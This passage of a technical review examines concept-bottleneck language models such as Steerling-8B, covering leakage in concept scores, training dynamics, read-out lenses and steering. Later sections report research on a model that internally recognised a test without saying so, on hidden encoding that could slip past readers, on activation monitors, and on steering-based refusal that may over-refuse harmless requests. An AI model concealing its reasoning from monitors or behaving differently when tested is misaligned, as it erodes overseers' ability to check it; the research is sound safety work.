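But the score counts unknown units as concepts. "Canberra" in the example above would score (3.0 + 4.2) / 8.0 = 0.90. The named concepts supply only 37.5% of its logit and a tenth of its lead over "Sydney". The score can also be high when the known and unknown contributions cancel. If the known part adds 3 points, the unknown part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 2, the score is 0.75, even though the final logit equals the residual's contribution.

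The share that comes from named concepts alone appears to be much smaller. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) reports the results of running Steerling-8B on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Known concepts accounted for 7 to 18% at each token and about 10% overall, while unknown concepts made up the majority. The test covers only one sentence, and the write-up doesn't give the formula behind the percentages, so they can't simply be subtracted from 0.876. Still, the result suggests that 0.876 should not be read as the share of the model's predictions that a person can understand.

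Individual concept scores don't show this share either. In the same test, a concept associated with "popular" and "famous" scored 0.98 at the word "popular". For "Python", the top concept, which related to data types in code, scored 0.75. A concept's contribution also depends on how strongly its embedding promotes the word, so a concept can be almost fully active and still contribute little.

In Guide Labs' small experiments, the contribution score also depended on the design of the unknown head. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 0.90 with a separate embedding for every unknown unit, but about 0.80 with the 256 shared patterns that Steerling-8B uses, because more of the hidden state ended up in the residual. The named concepts and their quality rating were the same in both versions.

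Removing the residual raises the score to exactly 1, since nothing else is left. The test model that Guide Labs trained this way had the large loss of ability described earlier, so Guide Labs kept the residual.

Guide Labs got a more encouraging result when it removed the residual from the finished Steerling-8B. In its February release, it reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. Dropout may explain some of the contrast, because it had trained the finished model to predict without a residual. These benchmarks are also a coarse test, since a model can often pick the right answer from a short list even when its probabilities have got worse. Measuring the change in next-token loss would be more informative. Removing the unknown part as well would be more informative still, because it would show how well the model predicts from named concepts alone.

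### When a score carries more than its name

In the most familiar form of leakage, a named score also encodes something its name doesn't mention. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Lowering that concept's score would still change every logit by exactly the predicted amount, but the concept's description would be incomplete because it omits gender.

Graded scores can easily carry information beyond the concept they are named for. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) give the example of scoring whether a bird has a grey breast. For a bird with a blue breast, a person would answer no, or 0, but a model might give 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is grey. That 0.2 helps to identify the species, but it no longer measures whether the breast is grey. They add that the risk is particularly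 severe when the concept scores and the final predictor are trained together, as they are in Steerling-8B.

Here is how the sports example could work. Let "Sports" score 0.7 on reports about men's teams and 0.8 on reports about women's teams. Suppose the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" comes to

20 × score − 15

where the −15 comes from other parts of the model. The difference is −1 for the men's team and +1 for the women's, so a score that supposedly indicates sport is choosing the pronoun.

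Teacher forcing limits this because a true label is either 0 or 1 and can't carry extra information, but the last stage of Steerling-8B's training phased it out. The independence loss doesn't prevent this, since it treats the known part as fixed and only pushes the other parts away from it. The concept loss does pull scores towards the labels, but only weakly once they are nearly right. For a label of 1, a chunk score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss and a score of 0.97 adds 0.03, so scores can still differ in small, informative ways.

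The most direct way to measure leakage is to use the concept scores to predict something the concepts shouldn't reveal. In the sports example, a researcher could train a probe to predict the team's gender from the "Sports" score alone. If the probe did better than chance on a gender-balanced set of texts that all had the same label, the score would be leaking. The audit of bird classifiers mentioned earlier similarly compared the species information in a model's scores with that in accurate labels for each photograph.

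Another approach is to limit how many concepts a model may use. Sun and colleagues mention a measure for this from image research, the Number of Effective Concepts. A classifier with hundreds of slightly leaky scores can reach high accuracy even if its concepts are poorly named, so it is fairer to compare models that use the same small number of concepts.

Ismail and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether the leftover part of the hidden state reveals the named concepts. They trained probes to detect the same concept from the concept representation and from the leftover part, then subtracted the second probe's AUC from the first's. (AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.) The gap was positive and remained so in larger models. The leftover part could still reveal the concept despite this gap.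 For example, AUCs of 95% and 85% would give a gap of 10 points, but a probe with an AUC of 85% still detects the concept well.

High detection accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. Steerling-8B's known concepts have an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text, which is good evidence that their scores rise when the labelled topic is present. But the invented "Sports" score could have an AUC of 100% and still determine whether the model writes "he" or "she".

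### What happens before the concept layer

A forum post about Guide Labs' release objected that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions, because training rewards scores that match the labels.

This objection goes too far for the final step, because the logits depend on the concept contributions, and lowering one while the residual stays fixed changes the prediction by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the earlier steps. By the time the hidden state reaches the concept layer, it already determines the logit of every word. In the Canberra example, the backbone has by then connected Australia with its capital. The layer can show that "Capital cities" was active, but not how the backbone arrived at Canberra, or whether it would have been equally confident about a city it had guessed.

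Guide Labs describes inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and says that it does not mean a person can understand the entire model. The guarantee covers three questions: which parts of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts resemble the output. Guide Labs notes that resemblance doesn't show that a text caused the output. The company's formal definition also requires every description to be accurate and the concepts to account for at least a chosen share of the prediction. A "sports" score that also carries information about other things would fail that definition, even if the arithmetic were perfect.

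The guarantee is narrower than the term "interpretable model" suggests, but it can be tested, and concept scores can be partly traced back through the backbone to the prompt. Ismail and colleagues describe a method for measuring how much each prompt word contributes to a concept score. It replaces the word's embedding with a mask embedding, moves it back towards the original in small steps, and adds up how much each step would change the score. This could show, for example, that the word "Australia" raised the score for the concept "Australian places", which in turn made the model more likely to output "Canberra". The method treats the backbone's 32 layers as a single function, so it wouldn't show whether the model had recalled a fact or completed a familiar phrase.

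## Watching concepts form during training

A concept layer might show what a model is learning during training, which a loss curve doesn't. If the score for "Elections" starts to rise on news stories about voting, a developer has some evidence of what the model has just learned. Guide Labs argues that its design replaces the problem of reverse-engineering a model with the simpler question of what the model learned.

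### What a developer can compare

The basic method is to run the same texts through two versions of a model and compare the scores. The versions can be two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during one training run), a model before and after fine-tuning, or finished models of different sizes.

Suppose the concept "Elections" averages 0.2 on a set of political stories after 100 billion tokens of training and 0.7 after 150 billion. The loss might fall from 2.95 to 2.93 over the same period, but that improvement could come from learning about elections, spelling or anything else in the data.

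A fixed list of concepts makes it easier to follow a concept through training, because a concept such as "Elections" is the same unit at every checkpoint. Sparse autoencoders fitted to separate checkpoints each number their features differently, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching the features afterwards is error-prone.

Even with a fixed list, a score can rise for two reasons. In this simplified example, the "Gratitude" score is the hidden state multiplied by the known head's weights:

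| Version | Hidden state | Head's weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Later, if the backbone changed | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Later, if the head changed | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |

The model represents the text differently only if the backbone has changed. A developer can check this by running the earlier head on the later hidden states, which gives 2.0 if the backbone changed and 1.5 if only the head did. This should work for a short round of fine-tuning, but a long run may change the hidden states so much that the old head no longer works on them.

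### Four scores across model sizes

Guide Labs used four scores to test whether concept layers work better in larger models: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and known concept alignment. Known concept alignment is the 1-to-5 rating of how well the words a concept promotes fit its name.

An improvement in alignment is the most informative of the four, because pretraining directly rewards progress on the other three but has no loss that ties a concept's name to particular words.

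For each score, Guide Labs fitted a curve to its small test models:

score = *e* ± *A* × *C*^(−β)

*C* is the training compute and *e* is the level that the score approaches as compute grows. The sign is plus for the two losses, which should fall, and minus for the other two scores, which should rise. All four scores improved with compute in both left-to-right and diffusion models. The fits had an R² of 0.50 to 0.73, so compute accounted for about half to three quarters of the variation among models.

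The table compares the diffusion models' forecast for 8 billion parameters with the scores of Steerling-8B.

| Score | R² | Predicted | Measured after pretraining | Measured after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 0.73 | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.52 | 0.919 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

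Guide Labs describes three of its four forecasts as close to the values in the last column. The forecast for alignment was good. The forecast for concept contribution was off by only 0.04, but this made the residual's share 12.4% instead of the predicted 8.1%, which is about 50% larger. Independence loss was better than forecast, though more than half of the margin came from the last stage of training, which used a revised penalty.

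A concept loss of 0.002 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. If the loss is averaged over the whole library and a chunk has ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The detection AUC of 96.2% reported earlier is better evidence that the concept scores follow their labels.

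The forecasts came close on three scores, which is a success given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest model behind them. It is less clear why scores improve with model size. Larger models may score better partly because their longer hidden states have more room for the same 33,732 concept embeddings. The comparisons are also between finished models from separate training runs, so they can't show what any one model learned between two points in training.

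### One model, scored every 50 billion tokens

During Steerling-8B's pretraining, Guide Labs saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens and evaluated each one on five benchmarks and the four scores. The trends within this run differ from those across model sizes.

| Score | Better when | Small models, as compute grows | Steerling-8B, as pretraining continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | Falls | Drops early, then rises slightly |
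| Independence loss | Lower | Falls | Stays low for two thirds of the run, then rises sharply |
| Concept contribution | Higher | Rises | Dips, then climbs from 0.62 to 0.85 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | Rises | Peaks near 4 in the first third, then settles back |

Three of the four scores got worse later in the run, which goes against the simple claim that more training makes a model more readable. But heavier masking and the declining use of true labels had also made the task harder, so the worse scores may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

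The validation loss fell quickly in the first half of the run and then levelled off, so it didn't reflect the decline in MMLU scores. The developers saw the falling benchmark scores and the rising independence loss, but expected some of the problems to correct themselves and let the run finish.

Afterwards, Guide Labs plotted the scores against the training schedules. MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, had peaked shortly before the average share of masked text passed 50%. To check whether masking was the cause, they trained the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens in two ways. With about 80% of the text masked, MMLU fell from 29.8% to 28.0%. With evenly varied masking, it rose to 41.6%. This is strong evidence that heavy masking had lowered the scores, but it came from benchmarks and a controlled experiment, not from the concept names.

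The developers discovered the model's weakness in mathematics and code only at the end, because their regular checks didn't include tests of either. They had thousands of named scientific concepts available throughout, but a score for the arithmetic concept can show that a text is about arithmetic without showing whether the model gets the sums right.

All four curves are averages, so they don't show when "Elections" or any other single concept formed. Guide Labs could plot individual concepts from the same 24 checkpoints to test more directly whether the layer lets developers see what training does.

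### Concepts nobody labelled

The named concepts can only show whether a model has learned something already on the list. Steerling-8B's roughly 100,000 unknown units could reveal things nobody thought to look for.

Guide Labs names these units from the words they promote. Besides the spelling and typing-error units, it found one that covers "you" in six languages and one that separates spelled-out numbers from digits. Guide Labs says there are thousands of such concepts and gives a sample of 50. A language model rated most units, known and unknown, around 5 to 7 out of 10 for usefulness.

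For comparison, Guide Labs applied the same procedure to random neuron directions in three ordinary models and found no clear pattern. This is a weak baseline, because researchers already know that single neurons are hard to interpret. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a similar model would be a fairer baseline.

Guide Labs also plotted all the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The known and unknown concepts fell into separate but adjacent regions, and Guide Labs concluded that the two groups are structurally different. Some of that difference may come from the design, because Steerling-8B builds the unknown embeddings from 256 shared patterns and learns each known embedding separately.

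The examples are still interesting because nobody designed the model to group the words for "you" across languages, and a short list of words is enough to show that it does. But the list shows only which words the unit promotes in the finished model, not which texts activate the unit or when in training it formed.

### Following features through pretraining

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks individual features through pretraining in models without a concept layer. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation on a given text but a separate direction for each checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training without matching features between dictionaries.

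They studied three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the vans". The method had four steps:

1. Find the checkpoints where accuracy or the hidden states changed abruptly.
2. Train a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer's hidden states at two or three of those checkpoints.
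3. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would shift the model towards the wrong verb.
4. Divide the size of the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all of them.

The last step gives a measure called the relative indirect effect. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its relative effects are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Pythia's accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The table shows the relative effects of some of its features.

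| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on particular word fragments early in training and more on broader grammatical categories later. Prepositions plausibly became useful because they introduce phrases that separate a subject from its verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is". The "man" feature is harder to explain, since its effect almost disappears at 4 billion tokens and then returns. That could be a real change in how the model worked or an artefact of the crosscoder.

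In OLMo, accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, but the hidden states kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. BLOOM showed a similar pattern. A model can therefore keep changing internally after its test score levels off, although these changes don't always mean that it is learning something new.

The relative effect doesn't show an effect's absolute size, so effects of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same percentages as the earlier example. Bayazit and colleagues limit this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The crosscoder also only approximates the hidden states. Replacing them with its reconstructions raised the next-token loss by less than 0.2 in most cases, but an increase of 0.2 would still raise perplexity by 22%.

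The study covers one area of grammar in small models, and people named the features by looking at texts that activated them. It still comes closer than Steerling-8B's published curves to showing concepts form, because it identifies particular features and estimates when each one began to affect the model's answers. The POLCA method described earlier uses the loss, so it can show when a group of examples became easier for the model but not which internal features were involved.

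Researchers can also use internal features to investigate a model that has learned to misbehave. OpenAI collected 35 pairs of answers from one such model, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. It ranked the features by how much more they contributed to the misaligned answers. The top 100 included features close to the words "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". This helps explain a problem after it has appeared. Predicting which features a planned round of fine-tuning will strengthen would be harder but more useful to a developer.

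### Information present and information used

A score can track a concept perfectly even if the model never uses that concept. Suppose the final hidden state has three entries, (2, 1, 3), and the third is high whenever the text is sarcastic. Suppose also that every word's output weights have a zero in the third place, such as (1, 0.5, 0) for "all" and (−1, 0.5, 0) for "of". A probe on the third entry would detect sarcasm every time, but setting that entry to 0 wouldn't change any logit.

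Earlier layers can have the same problem if later layers don't use some of their output. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features can both be active on a prompt but feed into entirely different later features, so that only one affects the output.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote thousands of pairs of similarly structured short texts, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The probes detected the concepts well above chance at every layer of Llama 3 8B after the initial word embeddings.

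A probe might do well because it has learned the concept itself from the training examples. The researchers planned two checks for this. One is to scramble the labels or hidden states while training the probe and see whether accuracy collapses. The other is to limit the number of weights in the probe, and they found that accuracy stayed good with fewer than 80 instead of the usual 4,096. This makes it unlikely that the probe learned the concept itself. But neither check can show that the model uses the concept, because neither changes the hidden state and observes what the model writes.

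Untrained networks are another useful control. Even with random weights, a network's hidden states depend on the words it receives, so a feature that responds to "vans" might not reflect any learning. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on completely random models, which is somewhat reassuring. Their own crosscoders could still reconstruct the hidden states of early checkpoints, but good reconstruction doesn't show that training produced the features. To test this, researchers could use the same procedure to name features from a trained model and an untrained copy, then compare how many of the names fit.

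There is also more than one way to split a hidden state into concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat text as the product of underlying concepts such as tense and topic. If the context almost determines those concepts, and some further conditions hold, next-word training leads to

*h* ≈ **A** × (log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text) + *b*

where **A** is a table of fixed weights and *b* is a constant. This would explain why simple linear read-outs often find concepts that nobody trained the model to represent. But working backwards from *h* is ambiguous. If two concepts contribute to one entry and the entry is 5, their contributions could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4. The ambiguity is worse when there are more concepts than entries, and Steerling-8B has 134,928 concepts and unknown units for 4,096 entries. Labels narrow the choice for its named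 concepts. For the unknown units, the main constraints are the training losses and the limit on how many can be active.

### Read-outs calculated without training

Most of these read-outs are trained with gradient-based methods, so it is unclear how much the read-out itself has learned. Some methods avoid this problem. Bidusa and Markovitch's concept layer, for example, has no weights to train.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team estimates which words a middle layer is likely to lead to. It calculates how a small change to that layer's hidden state would affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. For example, suppose a change to the first entry doubles by the final layer, and a change to the second halves. A middle state of (1, 2) then becomes (2, 1), the hidden state in the earlier toy example, so "all" again gets a logit of 2.5. (The real method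 also rescales the result.) The lens uses gradients to measure these effects, but not to adjust any weights.

An average over many texts can represent a particular text poorly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens. It groups similar hidden states, calculates an average for each group and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor read-outs. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did.

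### Read-outs in words

The J-lens produces single tokens, but many concepts need more than one. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of asking a model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first work out that the object is a black hole, but the J-lens shows only "black".

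The Concept Lens method has the model complete "black" into candidate phrases, using the original prompt as context. It then puts each candidate into a fixed text that ends with an unrelated fact about Paris, and averages the hidden states over that fact to get a vector for the candidate. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original hidden state.

On 2,400 questions of this kind, the intended concept reached the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens, averaged over five models. With an earlier method that uses a preset list of concepts, the figure was 21.7%. The test is fairly generous, because a top-ten rank at any of several middle layers counts as a success. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten 80 to 99% of the time, so the main difficulty was proposing it.

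Gong and colleagues also tested whether the models used these concepts. When they swapped one concept's vector for another's inside the model, its answers shifted towards those that fit the replacement. This is much better evidence that the model uses a concept than detecting the concept alone. In another of their examples, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but only the contradictory puzzle produced the read-out "contradiction between the statements". The model had apparently represented the contradiction, but this didn't change its answer.

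*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a model's hidden states. An encoder reduces the hidden state at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, an adapted copy of the model, receives only those concepts and the question. The two are first trained together to predict the next stretch of web text. The decoder is then trained on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

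With enough training, the decoder answered questions about a user's age and gender about as well as a system that reads the full hidden state, even though its training did not include such questions. In one case, the model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active at the time. The researchers suggest that liability influenced the refusal, but to test this they would need to remove those concepts and see whether the refusal changed.

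The concepts' names can also mislead. In one example, the system message implies that the user is male, and the relevant concepts are described as the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis". These concepts help the decoder infer the user's gender, but a person reading the descriptions would think somebody had mentioned Jeff or Luis. More training didn't solve this problem, since the average interpretability score began to level off at around 100 million tokens.

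*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does without a concept list. One model describes a hidden state in ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are readable or true. The two models could in principle learn to encode information in odd word choices that a reader would miss. Still, the descriptions became more informative over training, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

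Tools like these now play a larger part in Anthropic's safety work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

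## Changing behaviour by editing concepts instead of retraining

Steering means raising or lowering a concept's strength while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have steered models towards chosen news topics and away from complaints about price. They have also tried to steer models away from harmful answers, but the evidence that this works is more mixed.

### Raising a concept

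The simplest way to steer a model is to overwrite a concept's score. To get sports news from CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues set the "sport" score to 100 and the other scores to zero. The final layer's weights then make words about sport more likely.

Guide Labs instead adds a concept's embedding to the hidden state. It first scales the embedding to length one, which gives a direction, *e_c*. (To steer towards several concepts at once, it adds up their embeddings before scaling.) The edit is then

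new hidden state = *h* + γ × *e_c*

where γ is the strength. The same γ would affect the output much more for some concepts than for others, so Guide Labs chooses a target, τ, for the largest effect on any word's logit:

γ = τ / (largest value of *e_c* · *W_y* over all words *y*)

For example, take a model with a vocabulary of three words and a concept called "Publishing" with the direction (1, 0):

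| Word | *W_y* | Effect of the concept, *e_c* · *W_y* |
|---|---|---|
| publisher | (2, 1.5) | 2 |
| the | (0, 2) | 0 |
| problem | (−2, 2) | −2 |

The largest effect is 2. If τ is 3, then γ is 1.5, and steering raises the logit of "publisher" by 3. For a concept whose largest effect is 0.5, γ would be 6, which would also raise the logit of its top word by 3.

This calculation is exact only for a single addition to the final hidden state. Steerling-8B starts steering at an earlier layer and repeats it at every later layer, at each position that is still masked. Later layers transform the earlier additions, so the final effect can differ from τ.

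An edit can also produce a different kind of behaviour from the one expected. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary concept embeddings may rarely behave this way. Still, a developer can't assume that doubling γ gives twice as much of the same concept, or that two edits will combine as expected.

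### Lowering a concept

To suppress a concept, a program could subtract its effect from every word's logit, multiplied by a strength *s*. But subtracting a negative effect raises the logit. With *s* = 2 and the hidden state (1, 2), plain subtraction makes "problem" the most likely word, although it has nothing to do with avoiding the topic of publishing:

| Word | Original logit | After plain subtraction | After subtracting positive effects only |
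|---|---|---|---|
| publisher | 5 (71%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (4%) |
| the | 4 (26%) | 4 (12%) | 4 (84%) |
| problem | 2 (4%) | 6 (88%) | 2 (11%) |

Guide Labs saw the same thing happen in Steerling-8B. With a real publishing concept, plain subtraction lowered "ISBN" and "Penguin" but raised "problem" and "breakpoints". Its solution is to apply ReLU, so that negative effects count as zero:

new logit of *y* = old logit − *s* × ReLU(*e_c* · *W_y*)

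It combines this with a negative γ, which pushes the hidden state away from the concept before the model scores any words. The ReLU keeps the formula from lowering the scores of unrelated words, but the formula still lowers the score of "publisher" by the same amount in every sentence, even where it is the right word.

### Control of topic and tone

Sun and colleagues tested steering by having CB-LLM write 100-token passages without a prompt. A separate classifier, fine-tuned for the purpose, checked whether each passage belonged to the chosen category.

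| Dataset | Categories | Success at random | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

The scores clearly control the output, partly because adversarial training keeps topics out of the unlabelled layer. But choosing between positive and negative reviews, or between four kinds of news, is easy for a language model. The results table lists the ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 as having no steerability at all, although a developer could steer it by training it on texts that begin with the category's name and then supplying that name in the prompt. Without a comparison to that method, we can't tell whether a concept layer steers better than simpler methods.

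Steerling-8B offers a much wider choice of concepts. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gave the model the prompt "Things to know before you start: 1." Without steering, it continued with advice on installing computer games on a Mac. Nguyen then steered the continuation of the same prompt towards five different subjects.

In a larger test, Nguyen steered towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and a Mistral model scored the results. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes both steered scores as high, but Guide Labs' later instructions to the same kind of judge use a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means the concept is present but weak or indirect. If Nguyen used the same scale, 0.783 is not a high average, though it could include both strong successes and complete failures.

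Guide Labs' June technical report suggests such a mixture. On a late pretraining checkpoint, about a third of the tested concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The report also compares steering with prompting, which meant putting the concept's name and description before the prompt. The first three rows below cover 72 random concepts. The harmonic mean penalises a method that does well on only one of the two scores.

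| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the last stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting, but it damaged the writing so much that prompting scored better overall. Guide Labs attributes the damage to pretraining, which never included injected concepts.

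It therefore trained the model to respond to steering. In the last stage of training, it added four short phases, each a single pass over about 400 million tokens with a concept label on individual words. During these phases, the program injects a concept at the words that express it and adds two losses:

- The first is −log(concept's score), which is low when the concept layer registers the injected concept.
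- The second is −log(total probability of the concept's characteristic words), which is low when the injection changes what the model is likely to write.

For example, the second loss is 3.0 when the characteristic words have a total probability of 0.05, and 0.69 when the total is 0.5. The characteristic words are those with high lift, a measure Guide Labs also used in its human study of concept names.

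In a shorter trial run, the steering phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged. Steerling-8B's steering therefore depends partly on extra gradient-based training. The finished model's score of 1.148 is no better than the score prompting achieved on an earlier, weaker checkpoint. Guide Labs didn't test prompting on the finished model, which would probably have followed prompts better than that checkpoint did.

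Ordinary models can also be controlled without prompts, by adding a direction to their hidden states. Guide Labs writes that such control "is not possible in other existing models", but its own report cites several methods that do this. Steerling-8B's advantage is that its directions are part of the model, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer, which has built-in bottlenecks, with the more usual approach of adding a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary model. They steered each model towards 100 concepts, such as religion, space and war, as it continued 30 openings of news stories. GPT-4o-mini compared each result with the unsteered text and scored the shift on a scale from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average score was about 0.23, and the ordinary model's was about 0.18. The ParityTransformer also lost less fluency as the steering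 grew stronger, perhaps because each later bottleneck keeps only the strongest features and can discard noise that the steering introduced.

On that scale, 0.5 means "very subtle hints", so steering didn't work well on average in either model. The team steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the ordinary model at only one, because that worked best for each. That comparison is fair for two complete systems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. The scores also can't be compared with Steerling-8B's, because the judges, instructions and concepts were different.

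### Removing a reason from a prediction

A developer can make a classifier ignore a concept by switching off that concept's score. Sun and colleagues switched off "Overpriced" in their Yelp model because ideas of a fair price vary between people and places. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) did describe something as overpriced. Switching off "Unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and 313 of those reviews (85%) involved the concept. One review described a clean, pleasant taco shop with bland chicken.

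These percentages suggest that the edits mostly affected the right reviews. But 79% would be less impressive if a large share of all negative reviews mentioned price, and we don't know that share. The model could also have picked up price complaints through another concept, so it would help to know how many still led to a negative prediction.

The edit also made the model worse at its original task. Before the edit, the model correctly classified 98.06% of the 38,000 reviews in Yelp's standard test set, so it made about 740 mistakes. Even if the edit corrected all of these, it must have turned about 2,000 correct predictions into wrong ones, measured against the reviewers' own ratings. A user who doesn't care about price may want those changes. To check, researchers would need people to rate the same reviews while ignoring price.

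Sun and colleagues call this "concept unlearning" and describe it as forcing the model to forget the concept. But the backbone still detects complaints about price, and the prediction no longer uses that score. This makes the edit easy to reverse, but it also means the method wouldn't be enough to remove private or dangerous information from a model.

Bidusa and Markovitch made a similar edit by multiplying the "Economy" score by a discount factor. They show several Yelp reviews whose predicted sentiment changed from negative to positive, including one by a customer who liked the oysters and shrimp but found the prices too high. They don't report how many predictions changed, or how many of the changes had nothing to do with money, so the examples show only that the edit can work.

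Bidusa and Markovitch's main example of reducing bias is a model that assesses credit applications. A user lowers its "Politics" score so that an applicant's politics has less influence on the decision. The example is an illustration they didn't test, and the method may be less effective in practice. Their concept list for news also includes "Political activism", "Liberalism" and "Socialism". When the layer rebuilds the hidden state, it is designed to preserve every score the user hasn't changed, so these scores could still reveal an applicant's politics. A proper test would compare decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in their political content, before and after the edit.

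### Harmful requests

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept scores by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on two datasets that include toxic conversations. Two of the scores indicate whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. On test data, the chatbot recognised harmful requests with an accuracy of 99.96%, and 91.37% of its replies matched the setting the researchers had chosen.

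The two results measure different abilities. A developer could combine them by having the program raise the benign-reply score whenever it detects a harmful request, but if the rate stayed the same, about one reply in twelve would still not match the setting. The 91.37% figure also doesn't separate failures to make a reply safe from failures to make one toxic. The near-perfect detection may be partly due to the test. If most of the harmful requests came from one dataset and most of the benign ones from the other, the model could distinguish them by style. Requests from a new source, especially ones written to avoid detection, would be a harder test.

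Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a two-step procedure for Steerling-8B. A developer first audits a harmful answer by looking at the concepts that contributed to it and the training texts that most resemble it. The developer then either suppresses the harmful concepts or copies in the pattern of concept scores that goes with the sentence "I cannot help with that".

Guide Labs tried this on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a safety-testing dataset. The share of prompts that led to a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this is a larger effect than that of fine-tuning a Llama model of about the same size on 10,000 corrective examples.

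The share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a large drop, without any safety training. But 29% is still far too high for a public product. The test also used only harmful prompts, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score of 0%. Copying in the refusal pattern should make the model refuse harmless requests as well. To judge the method, we would need to know how often it spoils answers to ordinary questions about, say, chemistry or mental health.

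The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker still because it involves two models, Llama and Steerling-8B, with different training data and designs. The three conditions Guide Labs compared also didn't include Llama before its fine-tuning, so the result can't show which method improved its model more.

### From topics to alignment

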